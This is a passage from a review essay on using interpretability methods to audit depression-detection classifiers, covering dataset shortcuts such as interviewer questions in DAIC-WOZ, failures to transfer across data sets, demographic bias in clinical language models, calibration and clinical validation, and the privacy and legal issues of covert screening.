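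This argument is not very convincing. It would be odd for a person to express guilt in all thirty answers, including the ones about energy and problem-solving. Answers that combine guilt, low mood and low self-esteem describe a recognisable person, so a model that favours coherence might well maintain them more firmly. Most models with fewer than four billion parameters showed the opposite pattern, but this could simply mean that smaller models are worse at recognising such a person.

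The most useful result for detection may be that symptoms tend to activate one another. If a classifier has learned that guilt and low mood go together, a text about guilt could activate its low-mood feature even when the writer's mood is fine. A study of symptom circuits should therefore include texts that describe one symptom and explicitly rule out the others.

### What carries over to depression

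The methods used to find emotion circuits carry over to depression more easily than the circuits do, because depression differs from the emotions studied in its duration, its bodily symptoms and the way people describe it. Emotion research still gives good reason to expect that some attention heads gather emotional evidence from a text and that later layers connect it to a person.

A diagnosis of depression requires symptoms that last at least two weeks, while most of the texts in these studies describe a moment. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues likewise track the emotion relevant at the current point in the text. The researchers looked for a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was hidden or unrelated to the topic. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue.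 But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

A model may not need a lasting signal, because attention lets it look back at earlier sentences. In one study's example, a couple is planning a party, and their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The later layers still distinguished the two versions at the words about the party, which were identical in both. A depression circuit could rely on the same ability within a post. It would also have to represent duration, so that "I've cried every day this month" counts for more than "I cried all day". None of these studies tested whether models represent duration this way.

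There is almost no evidence about bodily symptoms. Lee and colleagues excluded disturbed sleep because it can't apply to an AI system, and also left out slowed movement, poor attention and apathy. Their features correspond to roughly three of the nine DSM-5 symptoms: depressed mood, worthlessness or guilt, and, in part, thoughts of suicide. Someone with loss of interest, insomnia, poor appetite, fatigue and poor concentration has enough symptoms for a diagnosis without any of those three. Zhu and colleagues' somatic vector suggests that at least one model represents bodily complaints, but emotion circuits are a poor guide to how a classifier would use those complaints.

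People often describe depression without naming an emotion. The heads that Tang and colleagues identified attended to emotion words about 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as chance would predict, so they might contribute little to reading "I can't get out of bed". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested six models on 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through the situation. In one, a woman's table is set for two, with a man's photograph and a small urn across from her seat. Probes distinguished these vignettes from neutral ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) in all six models. Accuracy in identifying which of eight emotions a vignette conveyed was 1% to 7% lower than when emotion words were present, and it fell least in the larger models.

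Patching gave a similar result. When Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes, the models became better at naming the vignette's emotion, regardless of which emotion the copied text had expressed. The activations seem to have carried a signal that emotion was present, but not which emotion it was. The eight emotions included ecstasy and admiration, so this signal would not separate good feelings from bad ones, and a depression detector that relied on it would also flag happy texts.

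The perfect score may also depend partly on vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extended the set to 192 vignettes, each with a neutral version of the same scene. In one vignette, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he finds that the fund has grown by 4%. The vignettes leave out emotion words, but scoring the texts with a simple list of positive and negative words still separated the two versions better than chance. This was because words for emotional events, such as "died", appeared more often when something bad had happened.

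A small transformer fine-tuned to recognise emotions also detected that the vignettes were emotional, but it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. This model is much closer in design to typical depression classifiers than the large models are, so the large models' ability to recognise emotions that a text doesn't name may not extend to classifiers trained on depression data.

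Depression can be even harder, because there may be no event to recognise. "The dishes have been in the sink since Sunday" could come from someone who has lost all motivation or from someone with a broken dishwasher. Matched pairs for depression would have to mention the dishes in both versions and change only the reason they are there.

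## When a circuit tracks the data set instead of depression

A classifier learns to predict the labels in its training data, and a circuit can explain only what the classifier learned. If the texts labelled "depressed" also differ from the others in some irrelevant way, the classifier may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one data set without reflecting depression. A circuit can then pass every test of faithfulness while tracking the shortcut instead of depression.

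### How a text gets its label

Developers label texts in five main ways, and each gives a model something to learn other than depression.

| Source of the label | Who counts as depressed | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared diagnosis | Someone who has written "I was diagnosed with depression" | Openness about illness, talk of doctors and drugs |
| Forum membership | Someone who posts in a depression forum | The forum's topics and habits |
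| Annotators' judgement | Someone whose text reads as depressed | What annotators expect depression to sound like |
| Questionnaire | Someone who scores above a cut-off | General distress, or a physical illness that disturbs sleep and energy |
| Clinical interview | Someone a clinician diagnoses | The clinician's questions, if the text comes from the interview |

Developers can delete the post in which someone declares a diagnosis, but that person probably mentions therapy in other posts too. The comparison group can also include depressed people who have never declared a diagnosis or joined a forum.

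Annotators' labels are circular when the goal is to detect depression. As Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, the same text both defines the condition and predicts it. Such labels are better suited to detecting descriptions of individual symptoms. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist labelled sentences in Reddit posts for the nine DSM-5 symptoms. A reader can judge from the text whether a sentence describes insomnia, but often can't judge whether its writer is depressed.

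A questionnaire score is independent of the text, but it is still a self-report. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) therefore treats prediction of the DAIC-WOZ labels as screening, not diagnosis. A clinical interview is closer to the reference standard but costs much more.

### Pooled accuracy

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, accepted only models with labels from a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9. Of the 440 articles they assessed in full, they rejected 253 for using other labels and another 127 for relying on public data sets such as DAIC-WOZ. They pooled 15 models from 11 studies. The median sample was 110 people.

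The pooled correlation between predictions and labels was 0.605 (95% confidence interval 0.498 to 0.693). With two groups of equal size, a model would reach roughly this correlation by classifying 80% of depressed people and 80% of the others correctly. Results varied widely, and real differences between studies accounted for about 86% of the variation (I² = 85.9%). The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 0.140 to 0.851. By the same conversion, a new model might classify anywhere from 57% to 93% of each group correctly.

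All 15 models underwent some form of cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of a data set and testing on the rest. This guards against memorising individual texts, but it can't expose a shortcut that runs through the whole data set, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts.

Models with clinicians' labels did better than those with questionnaire labels (0.688 versus 0.500), and Zhang and colleagues recommend clinicians' diagnoses partly for this reason. But all seven models with questionnaire labels used written text, such as messages and posts, while seven of the eight with clinicians' labels used transcribed speech. The kind of text could explain the difference, especially if some of the transcripts contained an interviewer's questions.

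Fisher and colleagues included public data sets but left out studies based only on social media. Pooled accuracy was 0.80 across 43 studies. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed people and the share of non-depressed people classified correctly, was only 0.71 across the 16 studies for which they could calculate it. Balanced accuracy is more useful here because if 70% of participants are not depressed, a model that classifies nobody as depressed has an accuracy of 0.70 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

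Of the 129 results in their wider review, 73 came from DAIC-WOZ or related collections. A shortcut in those interviews would affect a large part of the published evidence.

### The interviewer's questions

In DAIC-WOZ, a human operator selects what the virtual agent, Ellie, says from a fixed list of 191 prompts, based on what the participant says. Ellie may ask any participant whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, Ellie asks further questions, such as how long ago they were diagnosed and whether they still go to therapy.

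In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could exploit these follow-up questions. They used a Longformer, which is a relative of BERT for long documents, and a graph network, which links interviews to the words they contain and ignores word order. They trained one version of each model on the participants' words alone and another on Ellie's words alone. They also combined the two versions of each model, flagging a participant only if both versions did.

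The evaluation set had 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The table gives the macro-F1 and the number of errors the scores imply for each group.

| Text used | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.85 (5 errors) |
| Ellie only | 0.84 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |
| Both versions must agree | 0.79 (6 errors) | 0.90 (3 errors) |

Models trained only on Ellie's prompts did at least as well as models trained only on participants' words. For the graph network, the difference was a single interview, so the scores don't establish that Ellie's words are the better source. The location of the words that the Ellie-only graph network associated with depression is more convincing than the scores. They were concentrated in a short stretch, usually after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer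 trained on only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as with all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

In one interview, the graph network relied on only four of Ellie's questions. The question about a diagnosis was not one of them, presumably because Ellie also asks it of people who answer "no". The participant in that interview had been diagnosed at about age ten and had given up therapy as a teenager.

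A past diagnosis makes current depression more likely, but a detector that depends on it gives a clinician little information beyond what the participant has already said. It would also tend to miss people who have never seen a doctor about their mood, and finding them is a large part of the reason for screening.

### Does the effect hold up elsewhere?

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to two more collections and also used test interviews that had not been used to choose the models. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer scored lower with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), although the interviewer's words had been slightly better during development. The graph network scored 0.62 with the interviewer's words and 0.59 with the participants'. On E-DAIC, a larger successor in which Ellie runs automatically,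 the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'. The shortcut is clearly available, but how much it helps on new interviews depends on the model and the collection.

The largest gap between interviewers' and participants' words was in ANDROIDS, an Italian collection with diagnoses that clinicians made using DSM-5 criteria. In cross-validation, the Longformer scored 0.98 with only the interviewers' words and 0.79 with only the participants'. The interviewers had instructions to say little, yet the graph network used their prompts about family, work and the past week as evidence, so a model can learn shortcuts even when clinicians made the diagnoses.

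Some of the effect might come from transcription. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the researchers extracted the audio between participants' turns and transcribed it with speech recognition software. One of the resulting E-DAIC prompts is "Thanks for watching!", which Ellie presumably never said. This software sometimes turns silence or noise into stock phrases, so a model could be responding partly to pauses or background sounds.

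In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, Danylenko and Unold (2025) assessed 66 papers that estimate depression severity from DAIC-WOZ and found that 28 included the interviewer's words in their data. At least six had the same participants in the training and evaluation data, which lets a model recognise a person instead of their depression. Only 20 reported results on a held-out test set. When Danylenko and Unold trained their own model without this overlap in participants, it did worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

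Leaving out the interviewer's words is sensible, but it doesn't remove the cue completely. When a participant says that therapy wasn't helping, the answer contains much the same information as the question that prompted it.

What the interviewer asks also affects how much participants say about their symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, had a language model identify parts of each E-DAIC interview in which the participant said a lot or very little about symptoms. A text model's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy parts, while an audio model's hardly changed. This is reasonable for a text model, since a clinician would also listen for symptoms. But two equally depressed people could get quite different scores if only one had a chance to describe their symptoms.

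### Moving to another data set

A shortcut often stops working when the data change, so poor transfer is a warning sign. Ernala and colleagues argued in 2019 that models of mental health tend to fit the characteristics of a particular data set instead of learning a robust sign of illness. Harrigian and colleagues found in 2020 that some depression models generalise poorly across collections of online posts. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) summarise both studies and note that even three Reddit collections differ in their forums, time spans and ways of identifying depressed users.

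Recent tests have also found large drops. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a Chinese text model that had an F1 score of about 0.95 on its own collection of interviews, then applied it unchanged to PDCH, a collection of Chinese consultations in which 62 patients had HAM-D ratings from clinicians.

| HAM-D cut-off for depression | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| 17 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
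| 24 | 0.446 | 0.422 |

The three F1 scores are exactly what a model would get by labelling all 62 patients "not depressed", if 9, 35 and 50 of them fell below the respective cut-offs. The score rises with the cut-off because more patients then count as not depressed, which makes that label correct more often. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold, was also close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so a better threshold probably wouldn't fix this. On another Chinese collection, MODMA, the AUROC was 0.672, so the model could still rank people to some extent there.

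In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained transformers to sort posts from a Kaggle collection into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The three models with independent test results had an AUROC of about 0.98 on new posts from the same collection. This fell to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets.

These results are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they appear, because the comments and tweets had labels for emotions, not depression. For the Reddit comments, Pall and Yadav counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment as depression. A good detector should often disagree with such labels, since disappointment with a film is not a symptom of depression. The new texts were also shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection. Further training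 on a few hundred labelled texts from each platform raised the AUROC by 0.216 on average, but the models may have learned the new definition of depression as much as the platform's style.

Transfer between groups of people is harder to measure with the usual interviews. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) counts nine depressed African American participants and three depressed Hispanic participants in DAIC-WOZ, too few to estimate accuracy reliably for either group. The weak results for Black users in the Facebook study suggest that such estimates are needed.

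### Finding a shortcut by ablation

A failed transfer test doesn't identify what went wrong, because language, labels, text length and patients may all have changed at once. Internal analysis could help find the cause. Suppose a classifier reads whole DAIC-WOZ interviews, and patching shows that an attention head carries information to the first token about Ellie's follow-up questions. Researchers could ablate the head and measure accuracy on the original interviews and on copies without the follow-up questions. The numbers in the table are invented.

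| Classifier | Original interviews | Copies without the follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84% | 70% |
| Without the suspected shortcut head | 71% | 70% |
| Without a head that responds to symptoms | 76% | 61% |

Ablating the shortcut head lowers accuracy only in the set that contains the cue, while ablating the symptom head lowers it in both sets. Ablating random heads would again serve as a control. Replacing the follow-up questions with a neutral prompt, such as "Could you tell me more about that?", would be safer than deleting them, because the missing turns might also be a cue.

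Researchers who already suspect a cue can remove it from the text and retrain, as Burdisso and colleagues did, without studying the network's internals. For cues nobody suspected, they could run the same ablation test on sparse autoencoder features, such as any in the suicide-risk classifiers that respond to ChatGPT's writing style.

Another approach is to compare two classifiers, only one of which could have learned the shortcut. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) provides a suitable design for speech recordings from DAIC-WOZ. It has two training sets of 5,117 segments each, but in one of them 714 segments come from people who also appear in the test set. A component that matters only in the classifier trained on that set would be a good candidate for one that recognises speakers.

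### Race and gender in clinical notes

Nobody appears to have carried out this full test on a depression classifier. The closest work concerns race and gender in hospital notes.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B, an open language model, whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. They used 1,000 notes about women that did not contain the word "depression". For the gender test, they replaced words such as "she" with "patient", then patched in an activation from "The patient is Female" or "The patient is Male" at twice its normal strength. The model judged 3.5 percentage points more patients to be at risk with the female activation than with the male one. In a similar test of race, it judged 8.25 points more patients to be at risk with the activation for "Black" than with the one for "White".

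Symptoms can't explain these differences, because the notes were the same in each comparison. Doubling the activations makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, but stating the patient's gender or race in words had effects in the same direction (3.6 and 4.3 points). The model's judgement of depression risk can therefore depend on the patient's gender or race as well as on what the note describes.

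Ahsan and Wallace (2025) went on to use ablation in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*. They applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma-2 models reading discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In each model, they found a feature that responded more strongly to notes about Black patients than to notes about white patients (AUROC 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger). The smaller model's feature responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

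With this feature strengthened, the share of patients that the smaller model rated as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points. None of the model's written explanations gave race as a reason.

Ablating the feature worked well in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. That share fell to 46% after ablation, compared with 64% when the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes.

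Ablation worked much less well when the models had to judge a detailed case. Ahsan and Wallace prepared pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's stated race and measured the gap between the model's answers. They then ablated seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap did not change in three of the five tests. The largest gap, 0.51, fell by only about 0.05. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

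Race still affected the answers, so information about race must have reached them by a route these features didn't capture. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases race may be spread more widely through the network and entangled with clinical concepts. The autoencoders may also have missed some of the information. Without the paired cases, the small effect of ablation could have been mistaken for evidence that the models ignored race.

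Deleting explicit cues from the text may not solve the problem either. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that clinical notes contain detectable differences by race, and Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models can infer race even after explicit mentions are removed. Depression detectors could have the same problem with treatment history. A passage about therapy may reveal an old diagnosis but also describe the patient's current hopelessness, so ablating the parts of the model that respond to mentions of therapy could remove both signals.

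### An accurate explanation of the wrong task

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model, so it doesn't measure whether the labels are accurate. Suppose 1,000 people post in a depression forum and 1,000 do not, and clinical interviews would find depression in 600 of the first group and 100 of the second. If the labels are based on forum membership, a classifier that identifies the forum's members perfectly has an accuracy of 100% against them. Against the interviews, it wrongly flags 400 people and misses 100, so its accuracy is 75%. A circuit that reproduces the classifier's outputs exactly makes the same 500 mistakes.

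Ablation wouldn't reveal these mistakes if researchers measured accuracy against forum membership. Removing a component that responds to forum members' habits would lower that accuracy, so the component would look essential. A clinician might still notice the problem if the circuit responded mainly to greetings and drug names.

Annotators would label depressed people who write cheerfully as healthy, and a classifier trained on those labels would do the same. A circuit from that classifier would faithfully explain why it makes this mistake. The circuit would still be harder to criticize, because its parts would probably respond to descriptions of guilt and insomnia, as a clinician would hope.

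## What a circuit would have to show before clinical use

Even if a circuit is faithful and responds only to the writer's own symptoms, a clinic would still need to know whether the classifier's scores are accurate for patients. Most published tests of depression detectors don't establish that.

### Right about the text, wrong about the patient

To be valid for patients, a detector has to match an independent assessment of the writer, not just clinicians' labels for the text.

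*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on 1,635 posts, written by 153 people and annotated by clinicians for suicide risk. The system scored 0.82 out of 1 for matching the clinicians' four risk levels. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which predictions of later suicidal thoughts and behaviour were only slightly better than chance. Those studies used other methods, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a system that matches clinicians' ratings well won't necessarily predict later suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

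Posts also leave most symptoms unmentioned. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, language models marked a symptom as absent in fewer than 1% of their judgements, and almost always chose "unclear" when they didn't mark it as present. The DSM-5 threshold of five symptoms suits an interview, where the clinician asks about all nine, but few posts mention five. Even with cut-offs tuned on labelled posts, counting PHQ-9 symptoms missed 43 to 49 of the 56 posts labelled severe in one collection. Asking the same models directly for a severity level missed 16 to 33, though it also overrated many milder posts.

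The best reference standard is a structured clinical interview, in which a clinician asks fixed questions about the diagnostic criteria. The interviewer shouldn't know the detector's score, and the detector's text should come from outside the interview, so that the interviewer's questions can't reveal the diagnosis.

Few language studies have such diagnoses. *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models* (Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues, 2026) has them for 52 Chinese speakers, 23 of whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression using a structured interview. The researchers grouped transcripts by content and found a fairly strong association between group and diagnosis (Cramér's V = 0.55, where 1 would be perfect). The sample was small, so the confidence interval was wide (0.36 to 0.78).

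A validation study should also report results by age. In the larger French sample, content groups accounted for 19% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores, but when people described their last 24 hours, the groups accounted for 27% of the variation in age. A circuit that responded to talk of exams or retirement could therefore look related to depression in a sample where the depressed people were younger or older than the others.

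### From a score to a probability

How often a positive result is right depends on how common depression is among the people tested. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 10% are depressed according to a structured interview. The detector flags 80% of the depressed people (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

- Of the 100 depressed people, it flags 80 and misses 20.
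- Of the 900 others, it flags 180.

It flags 260 people, of whom 80 (about 31%) are depressed, so more than two in three alarms are false. A negative result is more informative, since only 20 of the 740 people it doesn't flag (2.7%) are depressed.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of those flagged who are depressed |
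|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 260 | 31% |
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 380 | 63% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 170 | 47% |

Research collections often contain a much larger share of depressed people than a general practice does, so a detector's alarms look more reliable in them. The last row shows how a circuit might help. If the circuit showed that half the false alarms came from posts about other people's symptoms, and developers fixed the fault without losing any true cases, the share of correct alarms would rise from 31% to 47%. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every setting, but they often differ because patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more severe symptoms, which are easier to detect.

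A classifier's reported probability can also be wrong where depression is less common than in its training data. A classifier is calibrated if, among people it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are depressed. A gap of 2 between the logits corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Suppose this is accurate in training data where half the writers are depressed. In a group where only 10% are depressed, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds fall to 7.4/9, or 0.82 to 1, and the correct probability is 45%. A circuit could explain exactly how the classifier reached 88%, even though that is almost twice the correct probability.

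Predictions can be right on average and still be far off for individuals. Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, predicted scores on the Beck Depression Inventory (0 to 63) from 3,151 weekly voice diaries by 284 German-speaking adults. Their best single model was off by 4.65 points on average, compared with 6.24 for a baseline that ignored the diaries, and its average bias was only 0.28 points. But 95% of actual scores were expected to fall between about 12 points below the prediction and 13 above it. For a predicted score of 15 (mild depression), that range runs from 3 (minimal) to 28 (the top of the moderate range). Errors also grew with severity, and the model tended to underestimate the most severe scores.

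### Following one patient over time

A monitoring tool's score has to change when a patient's condition does and otherwise stay stable. Researchers could test stability by comparing the scores of two texts the patient wrote a few days apart, before depression has had much time to shift. A large difference would suggest that the score depends heavily on what the patient happened to write about.

Sensitivity to change is harder to achieve. Emden and colleagues studied people who had recorded at least ten diaries and tried to detect when each person got worse. Detection was near chance for increases of at least 3 or at least 5 points, and modestly better for increases of at least 7. The models distinguished between people to some extent, partly because the sample mixed 128 patients with 156 healthy controls, but they were poor at detecting when a particular person was relapsing.

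Circuit research could help explain this failure. Researchers could compare a component's activity in texts that the same people wrote while depressed and after recovery. A component that stayed equally active would be tracking something lasting, such as a personality trait, a habit of speech or a history of treatment. It might still help identify people at risk, but it would be useless for judging whether an antidepressant was working.

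### What a detector adds to the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 is free, takes a few minutes and has been tested against clinical interviews. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs pooled those studies in the *BMJ* in 2019. In the studies that used semi-structured interviews, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 85%. At 10% prevalence, about 39% of the people it flagged would be depressed, compared with 31% for the hypothetical detector.

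A detector trained to predict PHQ-9 totals estimates a score that patients could provide by filling in the questionnaire. It could still be useful where people don't complete questionnaires, or where they play down their symptoms on a form but describe them in conversation. To test this, researchers would predict the interview diagnosis from the PHQ-9 alone, then from the PHQ-9 and the detector together, and check on new patients whether the second prediction was better. They would also need to check whether the improvement changed any decisions, since moving a patient's estimated probability of depression from 0.70 to 0.74 would probably not change the treatment.

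### Simpler models that people can read

Some developers avoid part of the interpretability problem by using a language model only to rate a text and leaving the final calculation to a simple formula. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, had a model answer 23 questions about each DAIC-WOZ interview on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, five covered language (such as how negative the participant sounded), and ten covered distorted thinking, such as catastrophising. A linear regression then combined the ratings:

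predicted PHQ-8 = b(0) + b(1)x(1) + b(2)x(2) + … + b(23)x(23)

Each *x* is a rating and each *b* is a fixed weight. If the weight for disturbed sleep were 0.3, raising that rating from 2 to 8 would add 1.8 points to the prediction, whatever the other ratings were.

The collection had 186 interviews. The researchers used 140 to fit the formula and 46 to test it, then tested it again on 86 interviews from E-DAIC. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual PHQ-8 totals.

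| Method | DAIC-WOZ test set | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|
| 23 ratings and a formula | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 3.22 | 3.31 |
| The same, with a medically trained language model | 2.59 | 3.29 |
| Asking the model directly for a severity score | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| Ratings unrelated to depression | 5.12 | 5.45 |

The readable version did better than asking for a score directly, even with the reworded prompt. But rewording alone increased the error by 0.3 to 0.45 points, which is a lot for a tool meant to measure the patient. The eight symptom ratings alone had an error of 2.97 on the first test set, so the system works largely by filling in the PHQ-8 for the participant.

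A clinician can see from the formula that a high sleep rating raised the prediction, but not whether the rating came from the participant's insomnia or a brother's. The ratings for slowed or restless movement and for self-focused language didn't track the measures that the researchers compared them with. A circuit that explained how the model produces a rating would be useful, and it should be easier to find than one for depression as a whole, because each rating is a narrow task.

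*A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2026) describes a model with only four numerical inputs: the share of words from a depression word list, an overall sentiment score, the average distance between grammatically linked words, and one dimension of a sentence embedding, a vector that a small transformer computes for the text. On 47 test interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the model had an AUROC of 0.760. The researchers chose a low threshold to avoid missing cases, which gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 57%. At 10% prevalence, only about 19% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

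The model has only four inputs, but it isn't transparent because nobody knows exactly what the embedding dimension, the input with the second-largest weight, measures. Mekulu and colleagues read the transcripts with the highest and lowest values and suggest that it reflects psychological tension. One of their high-scoring examples is a participant who mentions racism and police brutality. If talking about discrimination raises the score, the model will produce more false alarms for people who experience it.

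Emden and colleagues sorted their diaries into six themes. Diaries in the theme "Distress & care" had the highest average depression score (12.9), and those about work in education had the lowest (2.0). The themes make the collection easier to understand, but they don't explain any particular score, because the predictions came from the embeddings. The highest-scoring theme also included mentions of psychiatrists, clinics and medication doses, which a model trained on these diaries could use as a shortcut. Its average was still in the minimal range, so a diary's theme alone is weak evidence of whether its author is depressed.

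### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, because people could make the predictions from the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and users can't tell which ones. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one patient in ten gets a misleading account of their score.

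Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. An opaque score is also hard to combine with information the model didn't have. A clinician who knows that a patient has an underactive thyroid, which can cause fatigue and low mood, can discount the ratings for those symptoms in a formula but can't easily adjust a single score of 0.88.

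Part of this argument also applies to circuits. If a circuit recovers 84% of a classifier's behaviour, the missing part may matter most for an unusual patient. But Rudin mainly criticises explanations that imitate a model from the outside. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the network itself, so they can at least measure how much is missing.

Language is also a harder case than blood pressure, because something has to turn the words into meaningful inputs first. The results of Lee, Han and Woo support Rudin, since their readable formula beat a direct answer from the same language model. On the voice diaries, however, a readable model built on weighted word counts had an average error of 5.23 points, compared with 4.65 for the best opaque embedding. Readable models seem to be competitive when a language model supplies the inputs, but that earlier step is still opaque.

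The better reply is that circuits can help audit models already in use. A hospital may not soon replace an opaque detector it has bought, and a company may not soon replace a chatbot that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts. An audit can also succeed with an incomplete circuit. Showing that one attention head raises the score whenever a post mentions an antidepressant would justify a repair, even if most of the network remains unexplained. Rudin's argument seems right for new clinical tools, so developers should start with the most readable model that works and use circuit methods on the parts they can't make readable.

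### What a clinician could do with a circuit

A clinician with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to study a diagram of attention heads. A short note would be more useful, for example that the score depends mainly on one sentence and that the model has treated a sister's insomnia as the patient's own. The clinician could then disregard the score. A quotation from the text would often serve the same purpose with less work, because the clinician would see that the insomnia was the sister's. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, at least 97.7% of the evidence quoted by the two larger models appeared word for word in the post. A quotation wouldn't prove that the model had relied on that sentence, but the clinician could check the symptom directly.

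Studies of simpler explanations give little reason to assume that circuits would improve decisions. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The recommendations didn't significantly improve their choices. Clinicians made worse choices when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation than when they had no help, perhaps because a plausible reason makes a mistake more convincing.

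Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and by 4.4 when heat maps marked the relevant parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the loss was still 9.1 points, even though the biased model's maps often highlighted irrelevant areas. The difference between the two losses could easily be chance.

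Nobody appears to have run a similar trial with circuits. A good trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the model's score alone, with quotations, or with a summary of the circuit, and would include cases where the model was wrong for a known reason. The most important outcome would be how often clinicians rejected the wrong scores, since they could come to trust the model more without making better decisions.

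Developers and independent auditors are probably better placed than clinicians to use circuits, because they can spend weeks on one model and fix a fault for all patients at once.

### Access, consent and covert screening

Tracing a circuit requires access to the model's weights, or at least the ability to read and change its activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface usually provide neither. Researchers at the company that makes Claude found its emotion vectors. An outside auditor would need similar access from the company, or would have to study an open-weight model. Emden and colleagues used open models that run locally, so patients' diaries needn't go to an outside company. An audit applies only to the version examined, so a clinic would need to know whenever the supplier changed the model.

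Patients who agree to screening should know which texts the detector will read, who will see the score and what will happen if it is high. People who post on a forum haven't agreed to any of this. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of everyone a user followed and emailed the user when a tweet seemed to show distress. The app did not notify the people who wrote the tweets. A friend might have responded to an alert by offering help, but a bully could equally have used it to learn when someone was vulnerable. After complaints about privacy, the charity suspended the app within two weeks.

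Interpretability could make covert screening easier. A company that runs a chatbot already computes activations for every message. If it had a reliable direction for depression, it could score each user with almost no extra computation, and users couldn't tell from the chatbot's replies. Current symptom vectors aren't reliable enough for this, but research that improved them for clinical use would also improve them for covert screening.

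### The law in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban covers inferring emotions from a person's voice, face or typing rhythm, but not from written text, because text isn't biometric data. The example about text concerns the tone of an article, not the health of its writer, but the same reasoning should apply to both.

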